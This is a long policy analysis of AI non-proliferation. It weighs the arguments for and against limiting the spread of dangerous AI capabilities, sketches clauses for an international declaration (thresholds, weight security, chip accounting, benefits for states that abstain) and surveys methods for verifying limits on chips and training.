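*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, contains one of the fullest arguments for AI non-proliferation. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They propose that governments track advanced chips, that developers secure their models' weights, and that technical safeguards make models less useful to attackers. They also propose a red line against publishing the weights of a model with the skills of an expert virologist.

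The plan is aimed at terrorists and other rogue actors. For rivalry between the great powers, Hendrycks and colleagues propose a separate system of deterrence in which states threaten to disable one another's most dangerous AI projects.

The case for AI non-proliferation rests on four premises: some AI abilities enable mass harm, the risk is lower when fewer people have them, governments can slow their spread, and the downsides of doing so are acceptable.

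### Could AI abilities enable mass harm?

Some prominent critics of non-proliferation accept this premise. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, agrees that terrorists will probably attempt such attacks and that a single success could be catastrophic. She cites OpenAI's statement in early 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. Models have become far more capable since then. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* says that AI developers and the government testing institutes in Britain and the United States now treat a major AI-enabled terrorist attack as a credible concern.

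Kapoor and Narayanan reply that a bioterrorist needs not only information but also materials, specialised equipment and the practical know-how that people usually acquire in a laboratory. Governments can intervene when attackers try to obtain these, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. These obstacles are a good reason to expect most attempts to fail, but they are less reassuring if AI increases the number of attempts. Ten times as many serious attempts, each with the same small chance of success, would mean roughly ten times the risk.

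The premise is somewhat weaker for cyberattacks. Attackers need no laboratory, but automated tools have for years been better than people at finding certain software flaws, and Kapoor and Narayanan note that defenders use these tools effectively too. They still expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk.

### Would fewer holders mean less risk?

Keeping strong AI models from would-be terrorists clearly reduces risk, but a rule strict enough to do that also excludes many defenders. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) explains that defensive AI systems can learn what normal activity looks like and flag phishing emails, card fraud or malicious DNA designs. A hospital barred from using a strong model to find its own security flaws is safer only if attackers cannot get one either. For such reasons, the International Center for Law &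 Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* predicts that AI security will come to resemble cybersecurity or fraud prevention more than arms control.

Hendrycks and colleagues answer that attackers have a lasting advantage in some fields. A new virus could spread faster than anyone could develop and distribute a vaccine, and operators of power and water systems often take months to fix known software flaws. Amodei also thinks the attacker has the advantage in biology. The answer is convincing for pathogens but less so for software, where the same model that finds a flaw can often help write the repair, and where repairs are slow partly for lack of money and staff.

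A harder objection is that if only a few companies and governments have the strongest models, they gain power over everybody else. Amodei mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build better AI than the United States and use it for permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. Keeping AI from terrorists would not prevent this. Kapoor and Narayanan add that real enforcement would require licensing and restrictions on open-weight models, which would give governments control over what people may publish and build.

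Defenders of non-proliferation can reply that people can use a model without holding its weights. A single company could hold the weights, serve millions of users and screen for dangerous requests, which would preserve most of the everyday benefit. But those users would still depend on the company, and the June order showed how easily a government can exploit that dependence, when Washington cut off access to two models worldwide with one letter.

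### Can governments slow the spread?

Critics mainly attack this premise. Toner distinguishes policies that target the frontier, meaning the best models at the time, from policies that target a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice engineer smallpox. Although frontier models keep getting more expensive to train, any fixed capability gets cheaper every year after someone first achieves it, and misuse is a problem of fixed capabilities.

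Toner illustrates the difference from nuclear weapons by imagining that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Eventually, inspectors would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become both more intrusive and less effective.

How much time controls could buy depends on how fast costs fall. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, use an estimate that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance drops about tenfold every two years. On that trend, the wait until a group can afford to train such a model for itself is:

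years of delay = 2 × log₁₀(original cost ÷ the group's budget)

Suppose a company spends $100 million to train the first model with a dangerous ability. A group with $10 million could match it after two years, and a group with $1 million after four. This assumes each group can find skilled people and rent or buy chips, so the true delay may be longer.

An open-weight release cuts the wait to almost nothing, since the group has to pay only to run the model. The gap between the best closed models and the best open ones then matters most. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated this gap at four to seven months for cyber capabilities. It could be longer in biology if developers kept dangerous material out of the models they released.

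Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. Hedlin lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) recounts that the release of Kimi K3 shocked Silicon Valley because the model came close to American frontier performance. Some US officials then considered banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Such a ban might protect American developers from competition, but terrorists and people in other countries could still download the files. A non-proliferation rule that China did not follow would achieve very little.

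Confident predictions of unstoppable spread can be wrong. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* relates that in the 1960s the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, expected that eight more states might have nuclear weapons by 1973. Four of the eight, Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany, still have none. But those governments decided that they were better off without the bomb, and nobody can count on every small group with a few chips to make a similar choice.

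A short delay is still worth having. Toner calls the period between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", in which governments can improve DNA screening, stockpile protective equipment and repair vulnerable software. She supports limited efforts to lengthen it, including keeping new frontier models private for a while. Kapoor and Narayanan are more sceptical but accept that restrictions may help in the short run. On the evidence so far, governments could delay the spread by some months, or by a couple of years with Chinese cooperation. They could not prevent it indefinitely, so a declaration could not truthfully promise that they would.

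### Is the cost acceptable?

The burden of non-proliferation depends mostly on how broad the rule is and how long it lasts. A temporary limit on publishing models that give serious help with biological weapons would affect few people, while a permanent effort to keep a given ability scarce would affect more people every year. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) warns that controlling how AI spreads becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks beneficial uses as well as harmful ones.

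Industry has already objected to much milder measures. When reports of restrictions on Chinese models appeared in July 2026, 77 organisations signed a letter defending open weights, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* (2026). The letter, published as Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), compares open models to open-source software, which supports most of the internet and many US military systems. The signatories have money at stake, but the comparison is fair for models without dangerous abilities. Anthropic did not sign, and some people accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. Amodei denied this and asked instead for chip controls, action against distillation and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed.

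Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that the nuclear comparison inflates expectations and distracts governments from practical rules for particular sectors. This is a real danger for a declaration, because leaders could announce an "NPT for AI" and neglect the vaccines and software repairs that would protect people once the capability had spread anyway.

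For many governments, though, the main objection is unfairness. The NPT's cut-off date permanently divided the world into states that may have nuclear weapons and states that may not, and critics have long complained that the five permitted states have not disarmed as Article VI envisages. An AI version could lock in today's order in the same way, with the United States and China on top. Russia and China already object to an AI monopoly for their own reasons, but a country with no frontier developer and too few chips has good reason to worry. Going without AI would also be a much greater sacrifice than going without nuclear weapons, because AI is far more useful in ordinary life.

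A fairer rule would depend on what a model can do and apply to every developer, including American and Chinese ones. If nobody could publish the weights of a model with an expert virologist's skills, no developer would have a special right to do so, but some companies would still hold such models privately. To make up for that, those companies would have to accept outside limits on their models, as Article VI was supposed to ensure for nuclear weapons, and share the benefits, as in Article IV. Ho and colleagues suggest that access to advanced AI could give countries a reason to join, but caution that many of the societies that would benefit most lack the infrastructure and training to use it. Governments that are offered access in return for restraint will also want to know who can switch it off after the events of 12 June.

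## What an AI non-proliferation declaration could contain

No government appears to have published a draft declaration on AI non-proliferation, so the closest examples are treaties that researchers have drafted on their own initiative. Two of these are among the most detailed. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, want to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at every mental task. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a "conditional AI safety treaty" that would let companies keep building stronger models as long as each one passed its audits. A non-proliferation declaration would be less ambitious than either, but its drafters could borrow from both. Its clauses would probably follow roughly the order below.

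### Scope and definitions

The opening clause would set out which AI models governments agree to cover. Agreeing on a definition is difficult. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, notes that many definitions of AI exist. Scher and colleagues adapted theirs from an American whistleblower bill and concede that it is possibly too broad, since it might cover a spellchecker. A definition limited to today's machine learning would be too narrow, because developers could switch to a method it did not mention.

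One proposal defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test for that, so the proposal also presumes that any unauthorised training run above its limits is an attempt to build one. This presumption makes sense only if some body has the power to authorise training runs, and a declaration would not create one.

A non-proliferation text can avoid much of this trouble by defining the AI abilities that should not spread, such as giving a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. It would also need agreed meanings for terms such as "weights" and "release". *AI risk thresholds*, a paper written for the 2025 Paris summit by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, recommends that an expert working group write shared definitions.

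Governments would also have to decide whether to include military models. Scholefield and colleagues would ideally include them. Exempting them would make the declaration much easier to sign and would do limited harm to a text aimed at terrorists, as long as armed forces still had to guard their model weights.

### The threshold: compute or capability

The next clause would set the threshold above which a model needs special treatment. Drafters can base it on training compute or tested capability.

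Most researchers' proposals set a threshold for training compute, but their figures differ by a factor of 10,000. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) uses 10²¹ FLOP, while the campaign group PauseAI suggests 10²⁵. Thresholds in law have usually been higher. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ to identify models that may pose systemic risks, and an American executive order, since rescinded, used 10²⁶ for its reporting rules.

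Developers can estimate how much compute a model will need before training starts, but nobody can reliably predict what the model will be able to do. For this reason, Scher and colleagues settled on limiting compute, although they would prefer to limit capabilities. However, the compute needed for a given ability falls steadily, by a factor of three each year on the estimate they use. At that rate, a dangerous ability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today will take about 3.7 × 10²³ in three years, and a rule still set at 10²⁵ would no longer cover it. Developers can also improve an existing model with comparatively little extra training, so Scher and colleagues add a separate, lower limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of existing models.

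A capability threshold covers any model with a dangerous ability, whatever its size, but it is only as reliable as the tests for that ability. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous skill is probably safe, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. Answering exam questions about viruses, for example, is much easier than coaching a novice through months of laboratory work. Even a reassuring result is uncertain, because small changes in the wording of questions can change the score. The UK's AI Security Institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

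In autumn 2024, researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the University of Oxford and the OECD asked experts about this choice (Schuett, Choi et al., 2025, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*). Of the 379 people they invited, 166 took part, rating statements from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement).

| Statement | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
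| The limits of current tests make capability thresholds hard to set and assess | 1.21 |
| Compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| There should be capability thresholds | 1.13 |
| Compute thresholds should pick out models for further scrutiny | 0.68 |
| Some thresholds should be defined by compute | 0.28 |

The experts clearly preferred capability thresholds, but the quality they wanted most in a threshold was that outsiders could verify it, which is the main strength of compute. They disagreed more about whether to have compute thresholds at all than about any other statement in the survey. Private-sector respondents slightly opposed even using compute to pick out models for scrutiny, with a mean score of −0.17, compared with 0.79 for everyone else. Companies would bear the cost of that scrutiny, so their opposition is weak evidence that the idea is wrong,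 but it shows that lobbying against it would come from them.

The survey is two years old, and nearly half of the respondents who gave a location lived in the United States or the United Kingdom. It provides little evidence of what China or most developing countries would accept. Its definition of a capability threshold also took account of a developer's safeguards, so a dangerous skill might be acceptable if the safeguards were good enough. That is reasonable for a model that stays on a company's computers, but a limit for open-weight models has to depend on the skill alone, because anyone can remove their safeguards. Schuett and colleagues call this kind of limit a red line, and the experts supported having some, with a mean of 1.01.

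A declaration should use compute and capability thresholds in sequence. Models above a compute limit would have to be tested, and the results would determine what the developer may do with them. Most people who discussed compute in the survey team's separate public consultation also wanted to combine it with other thresholds. CFG suggests starting with a compute limit and plain descriptions of a few abilities, such as helping to synthesise biological agents or self-replicating, then replacing the descriptions with measurements as the science improves. Models below the compute limit can still be dangerous, so governments should also be able to order tests of them when they have good reason, for example when a developer has distilled a restricted model.

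Li, Zhu and Lyu, in *Toward Algorithmic Disarmament*, propose a more elaborate alternative, a risk score with three weighted terms. Compute enters as a logarithm, so every tenfold increase adds the same amount to the score. The score would not depend on a single measure, but diplomats would have to agree on the three weights as well as the cut-off, and each government would favour weights that spared its own companies.

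### A promise not to help others cross the line

Each government's core promise would be not to help anyone else obtain a model above the threshold. Article I of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the obvious source. Scher and colleagues go further in their own Article I. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), members would not have to enforce the ban on countries outside the agreement, but they would have to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to do so. Those measures could eventually include sabotage and military strikes on data centres. Few governments would sign a declaration that committed them in advance to tolerate an attack on a third country, so this obligation is best left out.

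A more modest version would cover governments' own conduct. Each government would agree not to give restricted weights to armed groups, pay for their training runs or host those runs in state data centres. Stopping private companies from doing the same takes national law, so the clause should also commit each government to propose such a law. Scher and colleagues list teaching and publishing among the forms of forbidden help, so a declaration that copied their whole list would extend a rule about weapons to the work of universities.

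### Guarding the weights and testing before release

Under a security clause, developers would protect the weights of any model above the threshold, and governments would set the standard and check that companies meet it. Scholefield and colleagues would require security audits, which accredited private firms could carry out, and they note that American nuclear power plants already undergo cybersecurity inspections. Scher and colleagues have no article on guarding weights, perhaps because their halt is meant to stop anyone from training the models most worth stealing, but they recommend better security as a step governments could take now. A declaration could name a standard and have each state report yearly whether its developers had met it. The detailed findings should stay secret because thieves could use them to find weaknesses.

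Testing before release matters most when a developer plans to publish a model's weights. The developer would give the model to an evaluator, and the government would ensure that the weights weren't published until the results were in. The Paris Call contains a looser version of this clause. The experts in the survey took a firmer position, giving a mean rating of 1.46 to checking models against thresholds before deployment. They preferred to have accredited outsiders do the checking (1.28) rather than the companies themselves (0.79). Testers should also try the model with its safeguards removed, because a determined user could remove them after downloading the weights.

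The clause would have to settle who bears the burden of proof. Righetti assumes that governments must show a model to be dangerous, and recommends tests convincing enough to justify stopping a project, such as a randomised trial of whether novices could make a bioweapon with the model's help. Miotti and Wasil argue that developers should instead provide evidence that their models are safe, as companies do in other high-risk industries, though they admit that nobody can yet explain how a model reaches its conclusions. Righetti's approach may be enough for a model that stays on a company's servers, because the company can withdraw it if problems appear. A developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model after release, which is a good reason to put the burden of proof on the developer.

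### Accounting for chips

A chip clause would ask governments to report how much advanced computing hardware their countries have, using figures from chip sellers and data-centre operators. Scher and colleagues want a full register. Within 120 days, each member would list the location and serial numbers of the chips in every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. It would update the list every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Scholefield and colleagues rely more on cloud companies, which would check who their customers are and report how much compute each one uses.

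A declaration could realistically ask for less, such as a yearly national total and the number of large data centres. Other governments could compare the totals with sales records and satellite pictures, but they would have no right to inspect anything. Most countries would have almost nothing to report, but the United States and China would have to reveal something of strategic value, so they would probably resist this clause more than any other.

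### Notice of incidents and access for evaluators

Under an incident clause, companies would report serious events to their governments, which would then warn other governments. The Paris signers have already pledged to share warnings about serious incidents, according to *Finland’s AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026). For non-proliferation, the most useful warning would be that somebody had stolen a model's weights, because other countries could then look out for the copy. The clause needs a list of reportable events and a deadline. The dispute procedure that Scher and colleagues drafted suggests a workable pace, with 36 hours for a government to acknowledge another's concern and five days to explain itself.

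Scholefield and colleagues also have a political reason for wanting incident reports. They suspect that people may accept strict rules only after seeing concrete harm, and reports would build up evidence of it.

Evaluators need different degrees of access for different tests. With black-box access, they can only ask the model questions, as a customer would. With white-box access, they can examine the model's weights and retrain it, which shows much better what an attacker could do with a stolen or published copy. The appeal on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland does not specify which kind evaluators should have. Scholefield and colleagues propose that public institutes do the sensitive tests with more than black-box access.

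An institute may get that degree of access only to models made in its own country, so governments would have to accept one another's results. Britain and the United States have jointly tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so this can work between allies. The US government seems very unlikely to accept a Chinese institute's results for a Chinese model. A declaration could help a little by having each government publish its test methods, so that others could at least judge how demanding the tests were.

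### Benefits for states that abstain

Countries that give up the right to build or publish certain models will want something in return. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the main reward for joining is access to AI chips. Members could normally buy them from one another, while requests from non-members would be denied by default. Scholefield and colleagues also consider trade and shared benefits the most promising incentives. They cite a study by Hoffman and colleagues, which found that treaties on trade or finance with enforcement mechanisms have generally worked better than other treaties. Under one proposal they discuss, an international body would certify countries that met its standards, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with the rest.

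A declaration cannot override existing trade agreements, so it would have to rely on incentives. Rich countries could promise computing time, training, or access to models that had passed their tests. A pledge to "promote access" would not commit signatories to spending anything, so the clause should state an amount and name who will pay. Given Washington's order to Anthropic in June 2026, it should also promise a minimum notice period before a supplier withdraws access.

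### Review dates

Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty hold a review conference every five years, and Scher and colleagues propose one every three years for AI. At the rate of progress they assume, the compute needed for a given ability would fall 27-fold between conferences. They would therefore let the head of a technical body, in an emergency, change the threshold immediately for up to 30 days, after which the United States and China would have to approve the change. Miotti and Wasil would have governments meet at least once a year, and Heim and Koessler think thresholds may need revising every couple of months.

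A declaration would have no technical body unless its sponsors created one, and leaders will not meet every few months to revise numerical thresholds. The practical solution is to put the thresholds in an annex that experts update each year. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests something similar for a treaty and notes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty also left the details of inspection to separate agreements.

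Reviews should be able to remove restrictions as well as tighten them. Once dozens of downloadable models have an ability, a rule against publishing another model with it burdens the developer without protecting anyone.

### What a declaration could take from the two drafts

| Subject | Scher and colleagues | Scholefield and colleagues | What a declaration could carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training above the threshold | Ban | Permission if model and developer pass audits | A promise to have models tested |
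| Who sets the threshold | A technical body, subject to American and Chinese vetoes | National AI safety institutes | An annex written by experts |
| Chips | Register of clusters, monitoring of factories | Reports on sales and cloud use | Yearly national totals |
| Research | Ban on work towards more efficient training or better AI chips | No limits | Voluntary restraint by scientists |
| Inspections | Up to 20 challenge inspections per country per year | Routine or challenge inspections | Visits by invitation |
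| Enforcement | Sanctions, then sabotage or force as a last resort | Each state enforces the rules at home | Domestic enforcement |

In general, a declaration can contain promises that a government can keep on its own without losing too much. A government needs a treaty to give outsiders rights on its territory, such as the right to enter a data centre or stop a training run. A treaty is also better when a country would lose badly by complying while its rivals cheated, as it would with a halt. Even the milder of the two drafts therefore needs a treaty at its centre, because it would require developers to pause when the safety institutes judged a risk unacceptable.

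The limits on research would be the hardest to adapt for a declaration. Scher and colleagues include them because better methods would otherwise let developers reach dangerous abilities while staying under the compute limit. They cite an estimate that a single invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold. To enforce the limits, governments would punish forbidden work, interview researchers and place American and Chinese auditors inside some organisations. These measures all require binding law. Scientists have occasionally held back voluntarily, as they did after the 1975 Asilomar conference produced guidelines against some of the riskiest experiments with recombinant DNA. But AI companies have far more money at stake than those biologists had.

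The two drafts also distribute power differently. Scher and colleagues would start with an executive council of two members, the United States and China, which could amend the agreement by themselves, while other countries could only make recommendations. This reflects who builds frontier models, but it would confirm the suspicion of many governments that non-proliferation serves powerful countries. Scholefield and colleagues would spread the work among national institutes, with regional ones for countries that cannot afford their own.

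Scher and colleagues sketch a hypothetical route to their treaty that begins with a declaration. The American and Chinese leaders would first promise to avoid certain uses of AI, and not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other vital systems. Later they would notify each other of large training runs and exchange confidential reports on their most consequential systems. They would negotiate limits only after that. The early steps would be useful even without the later ones.

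### Two sample clauses

The two clauses below are illustrations written for comparison and do not come from any government's draft.

> **Illustration 1, a vague clause.** We will take appropriate steps, in line with national circumstances, to prevent the irresponsible spread of dangerous AI capabilities.

A clause that calls only for "responsible" releases and "appropriate" steps would permit almost anything, because it sets no threshold or date and names nobody who has to act. A government could comply while letting a company publish a model with an expert virologist's skills, as long as it called the release responsible. Another could cut off foreign customers without notice and still comply by describing that as an appropriate step.

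> **Illustration 2, a checkable clause.** From 1 January 2028, each of our governments will ensure that no developer in its territory publishes the weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP until an independent evaluator has tested it as set out in the annex and the government has published the result. If the model gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon, the developer will not publish its weights.

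This would still let companies train models of any size, keep them private and sell access to them. They could publish a model that was excellent at cyberattacks, since the test covers only biology. They could also publish smaller models without any test. By the estimates Scher and colleagues use, DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so neither would need testing, but Llama 3.1 405B would. Lowering the threshold to 10²⁴ would cover all three, but at least 50 models had already passed that level by mid-2025, and evaluators would have far more work.

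Outsiders could check compliance with the second clause unusually well. Anyone can see when a developer publishes a model's weights and whether the government had posted a test result by then. They can also download the model and repeat the test. If the posted result was false, other governments would have good evidence of a broken promise, though the model would already have spread.

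## How limits on AI chips, training and models could be verified

Verification means checking that another party is keeping an agreement. It matters most between rivals, because a government that holds back while others cheat falls behind. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, argues that verification could widen the range of risks on which the two countries cooperate. Outsiders could use their own computers to check whether anyone had broken a ban on publishing certain model weights, because publication happens in the open. Most other limits on AI apply to activity inside data centres, where outsiders see very little.

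Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the task into four questions:

1. Did the declared training and use of models happen as declared?
2. Do the declared models, data and code comply with the rule?
3. Are known data centres doing any large undeclared work?
4. Does anyone have hidden data centres?

The system is only as strong as its weakest answer to these four questions, because a cheater needs to get past only one. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks: security features in chips, taps on the connections between chips, physical sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer could eventually answer all four questions alone, and using several would compensate for failures in individual layers. The scheme covers only large operations, which use thousands of advanced chips for months.

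### Why compute is the usual starting point

Ideally, inspectors would examine a model directly to determine what it can do. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a UN Scientific Advisory Board brief of 13 June 2025, says the science for this is still inadequate and that even developers struggle to verify many properties of their own models directly. The Board, whose scientists speak for themselves and not for the UN, considers compute one of the most promising things to check instead.

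It gives five reasons. Frontier models need a great deal of compute, and the large clusters that supply it are easy to detect. Governments can withhold chips more easily than data or algorithms, which anyone can copy. Inspectors can also measure compute. Finally, few companies control the supply, and one manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips.

Electricity would be a poor substitute because it has many other uses, as Baker and colleagues point out. Stored data and algorithms would also be poor substitutes because they take up very little space.

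### How many chips a violation would take

The size of the cluster that inspectors have to find depends on the threshold. Take a chip that can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly an Nvidia H100. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose that training uses 40% of this capacity. In one day, which has 86,400 seconds, the chip performs:

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

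A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP that lasts 100 days therefore needs:

10²⁶ ÷ (3.5 × 10¹⁹ × 100) ≈ 29,000 chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four draft agreements that would ban training above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. A training run needs only about 290 chips at the lowest limit and about 290,000 at the highest, so the number of chips inspectors would look for depends on the draft.

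To keep covering the same ability, a threshold has to fall over time, by roughly a factor of three each year on the estimates that Scher and colleagues and Ho and colleagues used. Both estimates date from before 2026, so they may understate the current pace. At a factor of three, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would need the following:

| Years from now | Compute needed (FLOP) | Chips for a 100-day run | Could satellites find the site? |
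|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 29,000 | Probably |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 9,600 | Borderline |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,200 | Doubtful |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,100 | Unlikely |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 360 | Very unlikely |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²³ | 120 | Almost certainly not |

The last column applies estimates by Koopmanschap and Barten to a site that nobody has tried to hide. A cluster of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs a cooling plant that looks too large for its building. The cooling for 1,000 chips resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. The cut-off at 10,000 comes from a single public study, whose software found every site above 10 megawatts and missed the smaller ones, though intelligence agencies may well do better.

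On these figures, a satellite search that works today would start to fail within a year, or in less than six months if efficiency rose tenfold each year. A developer could also train for longer on fewer chips (10,000 would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 290 days) or split the run among several sites. For reasons like these, Scher and Thiergart recommended in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that governments concentrate on tracking chips and not rely on finding secret data centres.

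### Registers of chips

A register would record the serial number, owner and location of every advanced AI chip from manufacture to destruction. This looks achievable for new chips because so few companies make them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only the Dutch company ASML builds the lithography machines for the most advanced chips, and only three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors at a handful of factories could record each chip before it left.

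Chips already in use are harder to register. Epoch AI, a research organisation, counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that owned them. But it located the data centres for only 15% of the total, though it searched only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that a fuller effort would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. If each matched the chip in the example, they could carry out more than 30 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once, although they probably belong to many owners.

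A register exposes fairly little. Baker and colleagues consider who owns chips much less sensitive than what the chips are doing, because a list of data centres doesn't help a competitor build a better model. An enemy could use the list to choose military targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite the same risk.

No worldwide register of AI chips exists. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, suggest that the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls, create one for exported chips. The bureau could then check entries by asking owners to send in randomly chosen chips within a day or two, which would leave little time to fetch a chip from another country. Owners already replace faulty chips, about 0.45% a year in one fleet of 1,056, so a few extra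 removals would not disrupt them much. Avellar and Grunewald would have owners send the chips to American embassies. China would be very unlikely to agree to that, so an international agreement would need a neutral office to receive the chips.

A trusted server can also check roughly where a chip is. The server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within two thousandths of a second means the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. Nobody has to enter the building, and the owner reveals only an approximate location. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at less than $1 million for the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. But the method works only when the chip is running and connected, and a capable state might be able to falsify the result.

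The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, could put such tracking into practice. As of mid-November 2026, negotiators were considering including it in the annual defence bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has called the bill's tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could comply (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this, but Foster's account is plausible because engineers have already built a simple prototype on H100s and Nvidia is developing its own location software. The bill covers only chips abroad, but in an agreement with China, the United States would have to accept similar tracking at home.

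### Inspecting data centres

An inspector with a copy of the register can visit a data centre, count the chips and compare serial numbers. Cameras can then show whether any chips leave. Scher and Thiergart think governments could begin such inspections immediately if the host country allowed them. The visits would reveal the building's layout and capacity, and perhaps some customers' names, but inspectors wouldn't need to see any models or code and wouldn't learn what the chips were computing.

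Inspectors need to check more than serial numbers. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Avellar and Grunewald recount the allegation that the group shipped the real servers to China, then showed inspectors non-working replicas with the right serial numbers. They recommend that inspectors test whether equipment works and check the identity of the staff who show them around.

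Video visits are cheaper than in-person ones, but AI could generate a live deepfake of a data centre full of the right chips. Auditors could make this harder by unexpectedly asking staff to open a particular rack or hold up a code, for example. Fixed cameras that cryptographically sign their footage would add some protection.

The timing of visits matters too. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the bill requires only "periodic" audits, and that even these are one of several options. Rehman has no legal training, but the point is sound, because an owner who knows the date can move equipment beforehand. Visits by invitation under a declaration would have the same weakness. They could help a country that wants to prove its honesty reassure other governments, but they would be poor at catching one that is cheating.

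### Checking what the chips are running

Two of the six layers use devices that inspectors attach outside the chips. Sensors measure physical signs of activity, such as the power the chips draw. Network taps copy a sample of the data passing between chips or servers. Inspectors compare the data from either device with the work the owner has declared.

With sensors, this works much like checking a company's accounts. A data centre with 50,000 of the example's chips can perform about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. If it runs at full capacity and the owner declares only 1.2 × 10²⁶, the owner has to explain the missing 5 × 10²⁵. But if the measurements are accurate only to within 10%, the owner could hide about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is small relative to a limit of 10²⁶ but 17 times a limit of 10²⁴. Baker and colleagues therefore see such devices as most useful where a small share of undeclared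 computing would do little harm.

Inspectors would also have to confirm that the declared work was genuine. Developers save copies of a model's weights as training proceeds. An inspector could repeat the training from one copy to the next, using the declared code and data, and check whether the results roughly matched. Checking a few random stretches takes far less compute than repeating the whole run. Researchers still need better ways to detect records fabricated to pass the test.

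Network taps give a more detailed picture, but the strongest versions would need new hardware very close to the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a simpler arrangement that records traffic where a cluster connects to the outside world, producing raw evidence of how the owner uses the cluster. Inspectors would still need other methods to interpret that evidence and look for hidden chips.

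A power meter reveals little beyond when the chips are busy, but taps and repeated training runs involve the code, data and weights, which are a developer's most valuable secrets. To protect them, Baker and colleagues suggest a small "trusted cluster" that both sides guard. The inspectors would supply and secure the computers, and the inspected party would make sure that little information beyond the verdict left the building.

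None of this is ready for use between rival governments, though some simpler tools already work when everyone cooperates. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that software can recognise AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. But nobody has systematically tested the software against owners who disguise their work, and no published study gives the false alarm rate for detection by power use alone.

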